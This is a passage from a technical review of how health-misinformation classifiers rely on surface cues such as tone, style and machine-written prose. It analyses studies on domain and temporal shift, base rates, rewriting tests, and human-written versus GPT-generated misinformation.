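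The study concludes that fine-tuned models are highly sensitive to domain alignment, the match between their pre-training texts and the texts they classify. It attributes the weaker scores to the abbreviations, typos and conversational style of WhatsApp. That explanation is plausible but inferred from the scores. Every test used messages from the same collection, and the four models differ in more than their pre-training texts. The scores also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.1 for three of the models, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

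The amount of data may matter as much as the match. With only 950 messages, logistic regression on BERTimbau's embeddings scored 0.75, which was slightly better than fine-tuning BERTimbau, and its results varied much less. Using embeddings from Qwen, a larger language model, raised the score to 0.79.

Some of the errors resemble those in the measles example. Misinformation in this collection has nearly three times as many capital letters per message as the other messages and more than twice as many exclamation marks. In one message, written entirely in capitals, the writer angrily blames a politician for deaths because he refused to buy vaccines. The medical annotators did not consider it misinformation, but 18 of the study's 20 models got it wrong. Sixteen models missed a short, calm message that the annotators had labelled as misinformation, in which the writer wondered whether "some vaccine"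 had gone wrong. These are selected examples, and nobody retested the first message in lower case, so the models may have responded to its political content rather than its capitals.

### Change over time

A cue can stop working even on the same platform. For example, a detector might learn in 2020 to associate "trump" with Constraint's false items. That association would become less useful once other people dominated the news, and the detector would have no rule for topics that emerged later.

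To measure such effects, researchers train on older texts and test on newer ones, then repeat this with a random split. *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination* (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two splits on five collections of tweets labelled by attitude to vaccination, not by accuracy. On tweets from November and December 2020, BERT's macro-F1 was 79.2% with the random split and 63.3% with the chronological one. On two other English collections, the chronological score was only about two points lower, although one of them covered almost a year and a half. The largest drop came from the collection covering the shortest period, the weeks after the first vaccine announcement, so the number of months between training and test texts is a poor guide to how far the score will fall.

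One tweet that the models misclassified only under the chronological split complained about "vaccine passes", which did not exist during the training period. With random splits, Mu and colleagues found near-identical tweets from the same days in both the training and test sets, so leakage inflated the random-split scores and explains part of the gap. Further pre-training on COVID-19 tweets reduced the performance drop on the 2020 tweets from 15.9 to 10.8 points.

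For general rumours, *It's about Time* (2023) found that random splits overestimated performance on every benchmark it tested. A classifier's decline over time isn't always permanent. *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment* (2020) followed classifiers of attitudes to vaccines over several years. They got worse, mainly on negative tweets, but by autumn 2019 all of them had returned to their initial performance, perhaps because old topics and phrases can come back.

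A detector can also make errors on later data because medical advice has changed, rather than because it learned a shortcut. *From Generation to Detection* (2025) defines health misinformation by the best evidence available "at the time". Suppose a health agency advises healthy people against wearing masks in March and recommends masks in May. An annotator who labels "Healthy people don't need masks" as accurate in March is following the guidelines, but a detector that learns the claim itself will wrongly classify it as accurate in May. The remedy is to update the labels or give the detector current evidence. The studies of vaccine attitudes cannot show how often this happens, because a tweet opposing vaccination still opposes it after the advice changes.

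### When misleading content is rare

A detector can also perform worse than expected in use even if it recognises each kind of page as well as before. Suppose 2% of 10,000 pages are unreliable, and a detector flags 90% of the unreliable pages (its sensitivity, or recall) and passes 90% of the reliable ones (its specificity).

| | Unreliable pages | Reliable pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
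| Passed | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are right, a precision of 15.5%. On a balanced test set, the same detector would have a precision of 90%. For half its flags to be right when 2% of pages are misleading, its specificity would have to be about 98%. A shortcut that makes the detector slightly worse on reliable pages can therefore add many false alarms. If specificity fell from 90% to 80%, false alarms would double to 1,960 and precision would fall to 8.4%.

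Estimates of how common misinformation is vary widely. Sun and colleagues cite a figure of up to 28.8% for social media posts about COVID-19. At 28.8%, this detector would have a precision of 78%. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh checked a random sample of comments on US news channels' YouTube videos, on any subject, and found COVID-19 misinformation in 1.7%.

Two detectors can agree on almost all posts and still disagree on most of the posts that either one flags. The two classifiers in *Beyond Binary Detection* gave the same label to 97.6% of 133,813 Reddit posts about cancer, but to only 35% of the 4,883 posts that at least one of them flagged.

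### An audit on YouTube comments

There is little evidence from detectors in everyday use. The closest example is an audit in which Yoo and KhudaBukhsh ran their detectors on YouTube comments from before the pandemic. Nobody could have spread misinformation about COVID-19 before the disease appeared, so the researchers could count practically every flag as a false alarm without labeling the comments.

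The detectors were tested on a million comments written before 12 December 2019 and a million written after it. The detector trained on CoAID flagged 62.2% of the earlier comments and 60.5% of the later ones. The one trained on COVID-19-Rumor flagged about 18% of each. The one trained on infodemic tweets flagged 2.0% of the later comments, close to the 1.7% estimated from the hand-checked sample, but it also flagged 1.7% of the earlier comments, so many of its later flags were probably wrong too.

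Yoo and KhudaBukhsh offer two explanations. A detector may have learned a shortcut, such as treating "hoax" as a sign of COVID-19 misinformation, and so flagged a comment calling an impeachment a hoax. Or it may have had no useful rule for subjects far from its training data but still had to choose a label. The second explanation seems likely for many comments, since the small datasets contain few ordinary posts about politics or sport.

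A detector trained on all the datasets together still flagged 14.3% of the earlier comments. The researchers then added 1,000 earlier comments that the detector had wrongly flagged with high confidence, labelled them as not misinformation and retrained it in two rounds. The retrained detector flagged 0.2% of the earlier comments and 1.4% of the later ones. The added comments came from the same channels as the test comments, so the detector may have learned what ordinary discussion looks like on those channels without improving as much on another platform.

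## Experiments that change the wording and keep the claim

Testing a detector on a new collection changes the wording, topics and labelling rules at once, so the detector's errors can have several causes. A rewriting experiment changes the wording of a text but keeps its claim.

Suppose a detector flags 70% of the excited posts in a collection and 20% of the calm ones. It may be reacting to the tone, or the excited posts may more often be false or mention vaccines. A researcher could test this by writing an excited version of every calm post. If the detector flags 50% of the new versions, the extra 30 points must come from the rewriting, because the claims and topics are the same. This test is stronger evidence than a correlation in existing posts, but it doesn't show which part of the rewriting mattered, since the excited versions might also be longer.

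### Rewrites and factual edits

An invariance test needs a claim-preserving rewrite, which changes a text's wording but keeps its claim and therefore its correct label. For example, the invented post "Honey is unsafe for babies under 12 months" is true, and it could be rewritten as "PLEASE don't give your baby honey before their first birthday!!! It isn't safe!" The detector should label neither version misleading.

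A sensitivity test instead needs a minimal edit that changes the factual claim. "Honey is safe for babies under 12 months" differs from the original by two letters, but it is false, so the detector should flag it.

If a detector passes an accurate text but flags an excited rewrite of it, the detector is relying on tone or on something else that the rewriting changed. If it passes a version edited to make the claim false, the reason is less clear, because a detector without the relevant medical knowledge would make the same mistake. Rewrites are therefore the better test for a shortcut, while factual edits test whether the detector can distinguish true claims from false ones.

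### Reversing a cue between training and test

Wan and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on 16 collections. Two of the collections consist of health posts. AntiVax contains tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, and COCO contains tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories. In the first set of experiments, which produced the sentiment results on Pheme, the researchers reversed the link between a cue and the label by selecting existing posts instead of rewriting them.

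The team first had to measure the cues. Ready-made classifiers labelled each post as positive or negative (the team left out neutral ones) and as subjective or neutral in style. Another classifier assigned each post one of eight topics, which the team merged into two groups. Health shares a group with sport, the arts and business, so the topic test can't show whether a detector treats posts about vaccines differently from posts about, say, back pain.

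For perplexity, the team used GPT-2, an older language model that estimates the probability of each word from the words before it. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(wordᵢ | earlier words))

If the model gave every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Stock phrases have low perplexity, while slang, typos and rare names raise it. The team split each collection at its median perplexity. Perplexity depends on content as well as wording, because a familiar true statement such as "Vaccination prevents measles" may be more predictable than a strange false one.

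The table gives the accuracy of the DeBERTa detector on the two health collections. For comparison, the team also trained it on a random set of posts of the same size. The numbers in brackets are the counts of correctly classified posts, calculated from the percentages.

| Collection and cue | Test posts | Random training set | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiVax, sentiment | 51 | 96.1% (49) | 90.2% (46) |
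| AntiVax, style | 14 | 100.0% (14) | 100.0% (14) |
| AntiVax, topic | 16 | 100.0% (16) | 100.0% (16) |
| AntiVax, perplexity | 55 | 92.7% (51) | 87.3% (48) |
| COCO, sentiment | 50 | 82.0% (41) | 66.0% (33) |
| COCO, style | 2 | 50.0% (1) | 100.0% (2) |
| COCO, topic | 44 | 84.1% (37) | 81.8% (36) |
| COCO, perplexity | 46 | 87.0% (40) | 45.7% (21) |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. The apparent doubling for style on COCO comes from one post, and both losses on AntiVax come from three. Only the perplexity result on COCO is clearly larger than chance would produce. Its 95% confidence intervals are 74% to 94% for the random training set and 32% to 60% for the reversed link. For sentiment on COCO, the intervals overlap (69% to 90% and 52% to 78%). Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some results may be due to randomness. They ran each experiment five times and reported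 the best run, which tends to raise both scores, especially the more variable one.

The other four trained detectors in the study also tended to lose more points on COCO than on AntiVax. They lost 20 to 32 points on COCO and 6 to 22 on AntiVax when the sentiment link was reversed, and 22 to 50 points on COCO and 4 to 9 on AntiVax when the perplexity link was reversed. All five detectors were tested on the same few posts, so their agreement doesn't make up for the small sample, but it does make it unlikely that a quirk of DeBERTa explains the difference.

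AntiVax may be less affected because it contains other strong signals that a classifier can use instead of these cues. On the five collections where DeBERTa's ordinary accuracy is above 90%, including AntiVax, none of the four reversals lowered its accuracy by more than 20 points. At least one reversal lowered it by more than that on ten of the other eleven collections. This fits the example of the 1,000 medical pages, in which the detector relied on whichever signal was stronger, although the stronger signal in AntiVax may not be medical content.

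Sentiment is also linked to the label in AntiVax before anyone selects posts. Among the posts with a clear sentiment, 239 of 301 misleading ones are negative and 223 of 279 true ones are positive, so the rule "negative means misleading" would be right about 80% of the time. A detector trained on random posts can learn this link too. Whether that helped or hurt it depends on which sentiment was paired with which label in the test posts, and the paper is inconsistent about this. An example in the main text has negative misinformation in the training set, while the definitions in the appendices imply that the misinformation there is positive. The six-point loss could therefore overstate or understate how much the detector depends on sentiment.

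Another weakness of selecting posts is that negative true posts may differ from positive true posts in more than sentiment, for instance because they report deaths. Rewriting avoids this problem by producing both versions from the same post.

### Rewriting with a language model

In the second set of experiments, Wan and colleagues had Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, rewrite every text in several ways. They used three general prompts, one for a paraphrase, one for a more convincing version in a calm and serious style, and one for a news item based on the text. They used other prompts to get a positive or negative sentiment, a formal or informal tone, or simple or complex words. In a final group of prompts, they told the model to write as a young or old person, or as a man or woman.

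The experiment on word choice shows how the team linked the cue to the label:

1. Llama writes a version of every post in simple words and a version in complex words.
2. The detector trains on the simple versions of the true posts and the complex versions of the misleading ones.
3. The test uses other posts and swaps the versions, so that true posts have complex words and misleading posts have simple ones.
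4. The team repeats the experiment with the opposite pairing and averages the scores.

The three general prompts give six possible pairings. In one, the detector is trained on paraphrased true posts and misleading posts rewritten as news items, then tested on paraphrased misleading posts and true posts rewritten as news items.

DeBERTa's average accuracy over the 16 collections fell from 80.2% on the original texts to 11.2% with general rewriting and 6.4% with word choice. The next table shows its accuracy on the health collections, whose test sets contain about 200 posts each. In the "no link" columns, the team trained and tested the detector on rewritten posts whose style was unrelated to the label.

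| Rewriting | AntiVax, no link | AntiVax, link reversed | COCO, no link | COCO, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original posts) | 93.0% | – | 79.0% | – |
| General | 90.5% | 11.2% | 73.3% | 6.2% |
| Sentiment | 89.5% | 20.0% | 73.0% | 5.5% |
| Tone | 88.8% | 5.0% | 75.5% | 4.5% |
| Word choice | 88.2% | 7.5% | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| Author's age | 88.5% | 87.0% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| Author's gender | 89.5% | 89.8% | 74.0% | 69.8% |

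Rewriting alone lowers the detector's score by only a few points, so the collapse must come from the link between style and label. The collapse also occurs on AntiVax, where the first set of experiments found little effect. A detector can evidently learn a wording cue from vaccine posts when the cue is strong enough.

The rows for age and gender are a control. The team linked these versions to the labels in the same way, but Llama hardly changed the texts. In one example, the "male" and "female" versions of a headline differ only in a capital letter and the use of "and" instead of a comma. Three experts who tried to tell such versions apart agreed with the intended answers no more than expected by chance. With no visible cue to learn, the detector kept nearly all its accuracy.

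### Scores far below chance

When the cue was word choice, the detector classified only about 15 of the 200 AntiVax posts correctly, and reversing all its answers would give an accuracy of 92.5%. As in the sentiment test on Pheme, the cue misled the detector because the test posts reversed the link between cue and label that it had learned in training.

The low scores don't predict how often the detector would be wrong in ordinary use. In the example of the 1,000 medical pages, sales wording matched the label on 90% of pages, but here the wording matches the label on every training post, so training never penalises the detector for following it. Even a medically trained reader could not tell from the training posts alone whether the labels stood for truth or for word choice. The test then reverses the link on every post, which is unlikely to happen on a real platform.

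To see what the score would mean in a milder case, suppose the wording matches the learned rule on a share s of posts, and that the detector is right on nearly all of those. Its accuracy on AntiVax would be roughly

accuracy = s × 100% + (1 − s) × 7.5%

This gives an accuracy of 54% if the wording has no link with the label (s = 0.5) and 91% if it matches the label on nine posts in ten. The same detector trained without a link scored 88.2%, so the shortcut would reduce accuracy if the wording matched the label on fewer than about 87% of posts.

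Wan and colleagues kept the AntiVax test set the same and gradually added training posts with the same pairing as the test posts. For every kind of rewriting except age and gender, accuracy rose sharply and approached 100% once nearly all the training posts had that pairing. This was higher than the 93.0% on the original posts because the detector could now use the wording to correctly classify posts that were difficult to classify by content. The same dependence on wording can therefore produce either a nearly perfect score or a score near zero.

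The team also checked directly whether detectors had learned sentiment by testing them on two ordinary sentiment datasets, each with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts. Accuracy rose by up to 26.7% after the detectors were trained on posts with rewritten sentiment, although the training labels marked only whether a post was misleading.

The detectors' confidence increased as their predictions got worse, so a moderator who checked only the posts with uncertain verdicts would miss many of these errors. Detectors designed to reduce bias also collapsed. Prompted language models, which had no training posts from which to learn the link, changed much less.

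### Checking that the meaning survived

These results are about surface cues only if the rewritten texts still make the same claims. To check this, Wan and colleagues asked three experts whether the two texts in a pair described the same fact. The experts judged 100 pairs of an original text and its rewrite, and 100 pairs of unrelated texts. Their average accuracy was 91.2%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.838.

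The experts' accuracy of 91.2% over 200 pairs probably overstates how often they recognised a rewritten text as describing the same fact, because the 100 unrelated pairs were easy to reject. If the experts rejected all of those, they recognised only about 82 of the 100 rewritten texts, and the strictest expert recognised 74. These numbers would be higher if the experts made mistakes on the unrelated pairs, but up to 18% of the rewritten texts may have changed in a way that an expert noticed.

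Using unrelated pairs for comparison also doesn't show whether the experts would notice a small change. A harder check would include near misses, such as a post with a different dose or with "may" deleted. The automatic checks have the same limitation. Overlap in wording and similarity in meaning were both much higher for the rewritten pairs than for random ones, but "Honey is safe for babies" would also score as very similar to "Honey is unsafe for babies".

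Some of the rewritten texts changed the facts. Wan and colleagues report that the news-item prompt added many invented details, and that the prompt for a more convincing version sometimes did too. A short post about a siege in a Sydney café became a news item that gave a start time of about 2 pm. The complex version of a post about a plane crash added a "calamitous loss of life". Rewriting a health post this way could add an invented study or patient, and a true post could become false while keeping its label.

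The paper also cites the small losses in the "no link" columns as evidence that the meaning survived. These losses show that the detector could still predict the original labels, but it could do so from the remaining vocabulary even if some of the claims had changed.

These errors could not easily cause the collapse by themselves. If 18% of the rewritten posts had the wrong label, a detector that judged every claim correctly would still score 82%. The errors matter much more for smaller effects. For example, the five-point loss on AntiVax after rewriting for word choice could come from altered claims, lost information or the detector itself.

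### Rewriting in a publisher's style

Wan's team planted the cue in the training texts. Researchers can instead train a detector on ordinary articles and rewrite only the test articles, which shows whether the detector has picked up a style cue from the data that developers normally use. Wu, Guo and Hooi did this for general news in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023). They asked a language model to rewrite real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and fake articles in the style of CNN, choosing both publishers for their popularity. The prompt contained only the publisher's name and the article, so anyone spreading false stories could easily use the same method.

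A detector that had learned to treat a newsroom's style as a sign of truth would label the fake articles real and the real ones fake. Its accuracy could also fall because a language model wrote every test article, and that prose may differ from the human writing the detector was trained on. To separate the two explanations, researchers could also produce the opposite versions, with real articles in CNN's style and fake ones in the tabloid's. The detector would do well on these versions if it relied on publisher style, but badly if machine prose were the problem.

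Rewriting health news in tabloid style particularly risks changing its meaning. An accurate report that a drug slightly reduced pain in a small trial could become a story about a breakthrough. A detector that flagged the rewritten story might be right, but the test would count this as an error. A fake article rewritten in CNN's style could have the opposite problem. If the rewriting model added "some people claim" to a false statement, the new sentence might be true.

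People who want to get a false post past a detector can make small changes to the post's wording, so researchers also study these weaknesses as a security problem.

### Contrast sets

A small number of careful edits by experts can be more informative than thousands of rewrites by a language model. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes a test built from groups of similar texts. The researcher starts with a text x and a distance d between texts, such as the number of changed words. The local decision boundary around x consists of all texts x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, together with their correct labels. A contrast set is any sample of these labeled texts.

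The method counts a detector as consistent on a set only if it labels every text in the set correctly. A detector that relied only on tone would give the same label to "Honey is unsafe for babies under 12 months" and "Honey is safe for babies under 12 months", so it would score 50% on accuracy and 0% on consistency for that pair.

Consistency is a stricter measure than accuracy, even for detectors with no shortcut. If a detector is right on 90% of texts and its errors are independent, it will classify all four texts correctly in about 66% (0.9⁴) of four-text sets. Researchers should therefore compare consistency scores only between sets of the same size.

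According to the paper, expert-built contrast sets should show more accurately than a random sample whether a model does the intended task. However, the result depends on which differences the expert thinks matter. For example, a set that varies doses and age limits does little to test how the detector handles invented references.

### Checklist-style tests

Contrast sets start from existing examples, whereas CheckList, the method in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), starts from a list of things a language system should be able to do, such as handling negation. CheckList borrows from software testing, where developers check each function of a program separately. It combines the list with three types of test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises. Besides the invariance test, these are the minimum functionality test, which checks one behaviour with simple examples,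 and the directional expectation test, which changes the input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction.

The following invented tests apply these types to a detector of false health claims.

| Ability | Type of test | Input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Minimum functionality | "Smoking causes lung cancer." | Pass |
| Ignoring tone | Invariance | "SMOKING causes lung cancer!!!" | Same verdict |
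| Negation | Directional expectation | "Smoking does not cause lung cancer." | Higher score for "misleading" |
| Ignoring the source's name | Invariance | "A blogger writes that smoking causes lung cancer." | Same verdict |

An edit meant to change only the wording can easily change the claim too. In the last test, the new sentence reports what a blogger wrote, which is strictly speaking a different claim. It could also be reasonable for a page-reliability detector to treat a blogger's statement differently from a cancer institute's.

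In one of the user studies by Ribeiro and colleagues, the team behind a commercial sentiment classifier used CheckList and found new bugs, although they had already tested the classifier extensively. In another, people who worked with language software wrote twice as many tests with CheckList as without it and found almost three times as many bugs. These results concern ordinary language tasks, not health misinformation. They suggest that a developer doesn't need to collect a new dataset to find failures that a same-source test misses. But the number of failed tests doesn't estimate how often a detector will fail in use, because the developer chose the examples to expose particular problems.

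### Rewriting tests for medical texts

The health evidence from these experiments comes from two collections of COVID-19 tweets, so it is unclear how rewording the pages would affect the medical page classifiers.

A rewriting test for medical texts could use four versions of each post: true and calm, true and excited, false and calm, and false and excited. A detector that relies on tone would change its verdict between the calm and excited versions but not between the true and false ones. The four versions would also show whether tone affects true and false posts equally. For example, a detector might flag excited true posts but still recognise most calm false ones.

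Medical reviewers would need to check every version for altered claims, such as "reduced tumours in mice" becoming "reduces tumours", preferably without knowing which version is the original. If people wrote some versions and a language model wrote the others, researchers could also check whether the detector was reacting to machine-written prose.

Testing more rewritten posts also gives a more precise estimate of how often the detector's verdict changes. If the verdict changed for 20 of 200 posts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 15%. If it changed for 5 of 50, the same 10% rate, the interval would run from about 4% to 21%.

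For page reliability, the reviewers would also have to rerate each version under the original rules, because changing only the form can change the correct label.

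## Comparisons of human-written and machine-generated misinformation

When a language model rewrites a post, it usually changes the style, so machine authorship can become a surface cue. A detector may treat smooth machine prose as a sign of falsehood or of truth, regardless of what the text claims. Two studies from 2023 found errors in opposite directions, mostly because their training data linked style to the labels differently.

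### From human posts to GPT-3 prompts

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Lies*, compared human-written misinformation about COVID-19 with versions written by GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They started with 12,408 false items from Constraint, COVID19-FNIR and COVID-19-Rumor, and produced the machine versions in four steps:

1. A topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, sorted the items into five topics.
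2. The team took the 50 most representative items from each topic, giving 97 news stories and 153 social media posts.
3. Researchers reduced each of these 250 items to its story, its purpose (report, instruction or commentary) and any evidence it mentioned.
4. They turned each summary into two prompts, one for a news item and one for an informal post, and ran all 500 prompts through GPT-3.

One prompt was an instruction to write a news item on how to kill the virus with boiling water, "according to a research study". The prompts included the claims but little of their original wording, so the style of the generated text came mainly from the model.

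Some of GPT-3's versions are not clearly misinformation. One original says that sunlight and hot drinks neutralise the virus and that masks don't work. GPT-3's news version credits the first claim to a new study from the University of Southampton. Its post version presents these ideas as misinformation and recommends washing hands and wearing a mask, although it also says that only high-risk groups can die of the disease. The study counts both versions as misinformation. In rare cases, GPT-3 contradicted the prompt outright, for example by warning that drinking bleach can be fatal. A detector that correctly left such a warning unflagged would be marked wrong.

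### Differences in wording

The team compared the styles using LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words from fixed lists for categories such as emotion. The table shows how much more or less often each category occurred in GPT-3's texts than in the human originals.

| Category | News items | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −80% | −90% |
| Positive emotion | +21% (not significant) | +64% |
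| Causal language | +49% | +50% |
| Tentative language | +52% | +52% |
| Risk | +49% | +81% |
| Certainty | +7% (not significant) | +11% (not significant) |

These percentages are relative, so a large one can reflect a small absolute change. If informal words made up 1% of the original posts, a 90% fall would remove fewer than one word in a hundred.

Three researchers also read the pairs. They found that GPT-3 had added details in 339 of the 500 texts, drawn a conclusion in 148 and acknowledged some uncertainty or limitation in 66. One original said that, according to doctors, inhaling steam through the nose eradicates the virus. GPT-3's version quoted a named infectious disease specialist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center explaining how the steam works.

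Some of the human-written originals read like fact-checkers' descriptions, so the comparison is not purely between human and machine styles. One original reports that people have shared a photo of an embracing couple "alongside a claim" that it shows two Italian doctors who died of COVID-19. GPT-3's version announces the doctors' deaths "with great sadness". Some of the added emotion therefore comes from comparing a neutral description of a rumour with the rumour itself. The team replaced fact-checkers' corrections when it chose the 250 items, but "post", "image" and "quote" are still among the words most typical of the human texts.

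### Falsehoods that passed as true

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues then tested the detector that had won the Constraint shared task, a version of COVID-Twitter-BERT with a weighted F1 of 98.7% on the task's own test. They gave it 500 human-written and 500 machine-written items, all labelled as misinformation and none used in its training. It caught nearly all of both, missing two human-written items (99.6% recall) and 27 machine-written ones (94.6% recall), a difference far too large to be chance.

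The human-written and GPT-3 halves of the test also differed in source and length. Constraint supplied 41% of the study's pool of human misinformation, so the test was probably close to a same-source test for some of the human items. The GPT-3 texts were longer than typical training items. They averaged 119 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 90 words, roughly four times the length of Constraint's fake items.

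The 27 missed texts tended to sound like official announcements, as Constraint's true items do. They used phrases such as "taking steps to prevent", and 21 named an authority such as the WHO or a government. However, "government" is one of the words most typical of GPT-3's texts, so many of the 473 texts that the detector caught may also name authorities. Thirteen of the missed texts also mixed false statements with true ones, which would make them harder for any detector to catch.

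Recall on false texts also doesn't measure how well the detector recognises true ones. The RoBERTa detector that Bang and colleagues trained on Constraint flagged nearly all the false tweets in a second set, but also most of the true ones. If the shared-task winner also tends to flag any text that doesn't resemble Constraint's official updates, its 94.6% recall on GPT-3's texts could have little to do with the claims in them.

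### Why machine text met more checklist criteria

Guides for readers often recommend checking a text's sources, its evidence and whether it considers other explanations. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues turned such advice from the journalists Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel into a list of features and looked for these features in 120 of the pairs. The table gives the share of texts with each feature, separately for the 60 pairs with a machine-written news item and the 60 with a machine-written post.

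| Feature | News pairs: human | News pairs: machine | Post pairs: human | Post pairs: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details that make a source credible | 11.7% | 38.3% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Statistics | 1.7% | 15.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Statements from experts, studies or institutions | 6.7% | 31.7% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Alternatives or uncertainty | 1.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Different standpoints | 1.7% | 13.3% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

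Every feature was more common in the machine texts than in the human ones, but each was still missing from most machine texts. The increase in sources and evidence came almost entirely from the news items. GPT-3's posts differed little from the human texts in their use of sources and evidence, though they mentioned alternatives more often. They also used assertive language such as "must" more often (41.7% against 11.7%), so they didn't sound more cautious overall.

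The difference between news and posts may explain why machine text did well on this list. News reports usually attach an institution, a journal and a sample size to a study, and a model trained on large amounts of news reproduces these conventions when prompted for a news item. One of GPT-3's texts cites a study in *Nature* with data from more than 25,000 people in 25 countries. Phrases such as "more research is needed" are also typical of news reports, and they make a claim look carefully tested even if nobody has tested it. The prompts contributed too, because 112 of the 250 originals mentioned some evidence and the prompts included it. Longer texts also have more room for sources and caveats.

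As with the HONcode checks, a text can have all these features even if no real study supports it. A reader or a program has to look up the source to tell a real citation from a fabricated one.

### Detectors that treat machine style as fake

In general news, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) found the opposite error in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They used political articles from PolitiFact and celebrity news from GossipCop, the two parts of FakeNewsNet. They gave ChatGPT the title and description of each fake article and asked it to write a new fake article. They added the resulting 97 political and 4,084 celebrity fakes to the original datasets to create PolitiFact++ and GossipCop++.

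The researchers trained detectors on true human-written articles, human-written fakes and an equal number of machine-written fakes. On GossipCop++, the detector built on RoBERTa-large caught 99.9% of the machine-written fakes but only 78.0% of the human-written ones. It correctly classified 80.9% of the true human-written articles as true. The other nine models also caught more of the machine-written fakes, detecting at least 97.9% of them and at most 71.7% of the human-written ones.

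These scores don't show that the detectors were good at recognising false claims in machine-written text, because every machine-written article in the training data was labelled "fake" and its style alone was enough to classify it. All the machine-written articles in the test set were fake too. They made up a quarter of the set, human-written fakes made up another quarter, and the remaining half were true and human-written. A rule that flagged every machine-written article and passed everything else would be right on 75% of the test set without judging any claims, compared with 84.9% for RoBERTa-large.

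To test whether the detectors relied on machine style, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. RoBERTa-large wrongly flagged 75.8% of these paraphrases, compared with 19.1% of the true human-written articles. The other models wrongly flagged between 42% and 69% of the paraphrases. When the researchers added paraphrased true articles to the training data, RoBERTa-large wrongly flagged 9.3%.

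Some of the paraphrases may have changed the facts. Two of the researchers compared samples of the paraphrases with their originals for readability, credibility and news style, and a program scored the pairs' similarity in meaning at an average of 0.95 out of 1. Neither check would reliably catch a wrong date or a missing "not". But such mistakes would have to affect more than half of the paraphrases to explain the result, and the improvement after retraining makes that very unlikely.

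In another experiment, the team trained a logistic regression classifier on measures of style, complexity and emotion, then removed the features that differed significantly between human-written and machine-written fakes. The classifier then caught 86.5% of machine-written fakes, down from 95.8%, and 53.9% of human-written fakes, up from 47.3%. The removed features therefore explain part of the bias. The remaining gap of 33 points suggests that the other features in combination still reveal machine authorship, or that these machine-written fakes are easier to recognise.

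### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Formal prose was associated with the label "real" in the Constraint dataset, so the detector in *Synthetic Lies* classified some of GPT-3's formally written falsehoods as real. The detectors of Su, Zhuo and colleagues flagged true articles as fake when they were written in the style of machine-generated text, because all such text in the training data was labelled "fake".

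The two studies also differ in subject, generator and text length, so comparing them can't prove this explanation. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023), a follow-up on general news, tests it more directly by varying the share of machine-written articles in each training class while keeping the test articles the same. The table gives the results for RoBERTa-large on GossipCop++.

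| True training articles | Fake training articles | Machine-written fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| All human | One-third machine | About 99% |
| Half machine | All human | 20.4% |
| All machine | All human | 4.4% |
| All machine | One-third machine | 98.0% |

When only the true training articles included machine-written text, the detector classified most machine-written fakes as true. When only the fake training articles included it, the detector caught nearly all machine-written fakes, but its accuracy on true machine-written articles dropped sharply. The detector can also miss human-written fakes. When a machine had written half the true training articles and all the fake ones, it caught only 26.2% of the human-written fakes.

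Machine style doesn't explain the last row, because it occurred in both classes and the detector still caught 98.0% of the machine-written fakes. Su, Cardie and Nakov suggest that the truth of machine-written articles may be easier to judge. However, ChatGPT produced the true texts by paraphrasing existing articles and made up the fake ones from a title and description. The detector could have learned to tell paraphrases from invented articles, which would be another shortcut.

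A detector trained only on human-written articles did nearly as well on machine-written articles as on human ones. The true and fake human articles in this collection are quite similar in style, so the detector may not have learned to link polished prose with either label. This result may not hold elsewhere. In *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (2024), which also covers general news, fine-tuned language models often misclassified machine-written fakes as real, particularly a model that had already been trained on human-written fakes. A developer therefore can't assume that leaving machine text out of the training data prevents these errors. They also depend on which human texts the machine prose resembles and how those texts are labeled.

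### Training on formal and informal misinformation

If a detector passes formal falsehoods because its training data link formal prose with truth, adding formal falsehoods to the data should help. *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models* (2026), the study in which Shen trained BERT on Constraint and COVID19-FNIR together, tested this idea. Besides the same-source test, where the detector reached 98% accuracy, the study included a test on 500 machine-written falsehoods. The detector accepted 15 of them as true, compared with 27 for the one in *Synthetic Lies*. (The paper's text credits the 500 items to another study, but the results it compares with are those of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues.)

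The paper describes this as a 44% reduction in false positives. It treats "not misinformation" as the positive label, so its false positives are misleading texts that the detector missed, which are usually called false negatives.

The paper credits the mixture of formal and informal language. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the earlier detector used a different model, COVID-Twitter-BERT, and was trained on Constraint alone. A fairer test would be to train the same BERT model separately on Constraint, on COVID19-FNIR and on an equally large mixture of the two. The difference between 27 and 15 errors is also small. If the two detectors were equally good and the results came from separate samples, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Because both detectors classified the same texts, comparing their results text by text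 would give a better estimate.

Some of the claims may also have been in the detector's training data. Both of its training datasets supplied originals for the GPT-3 prompts, so it may have been trained on the human version of a story and then tested on the machine version. It could then recognise the story without having learned anything general about formal misinformation.

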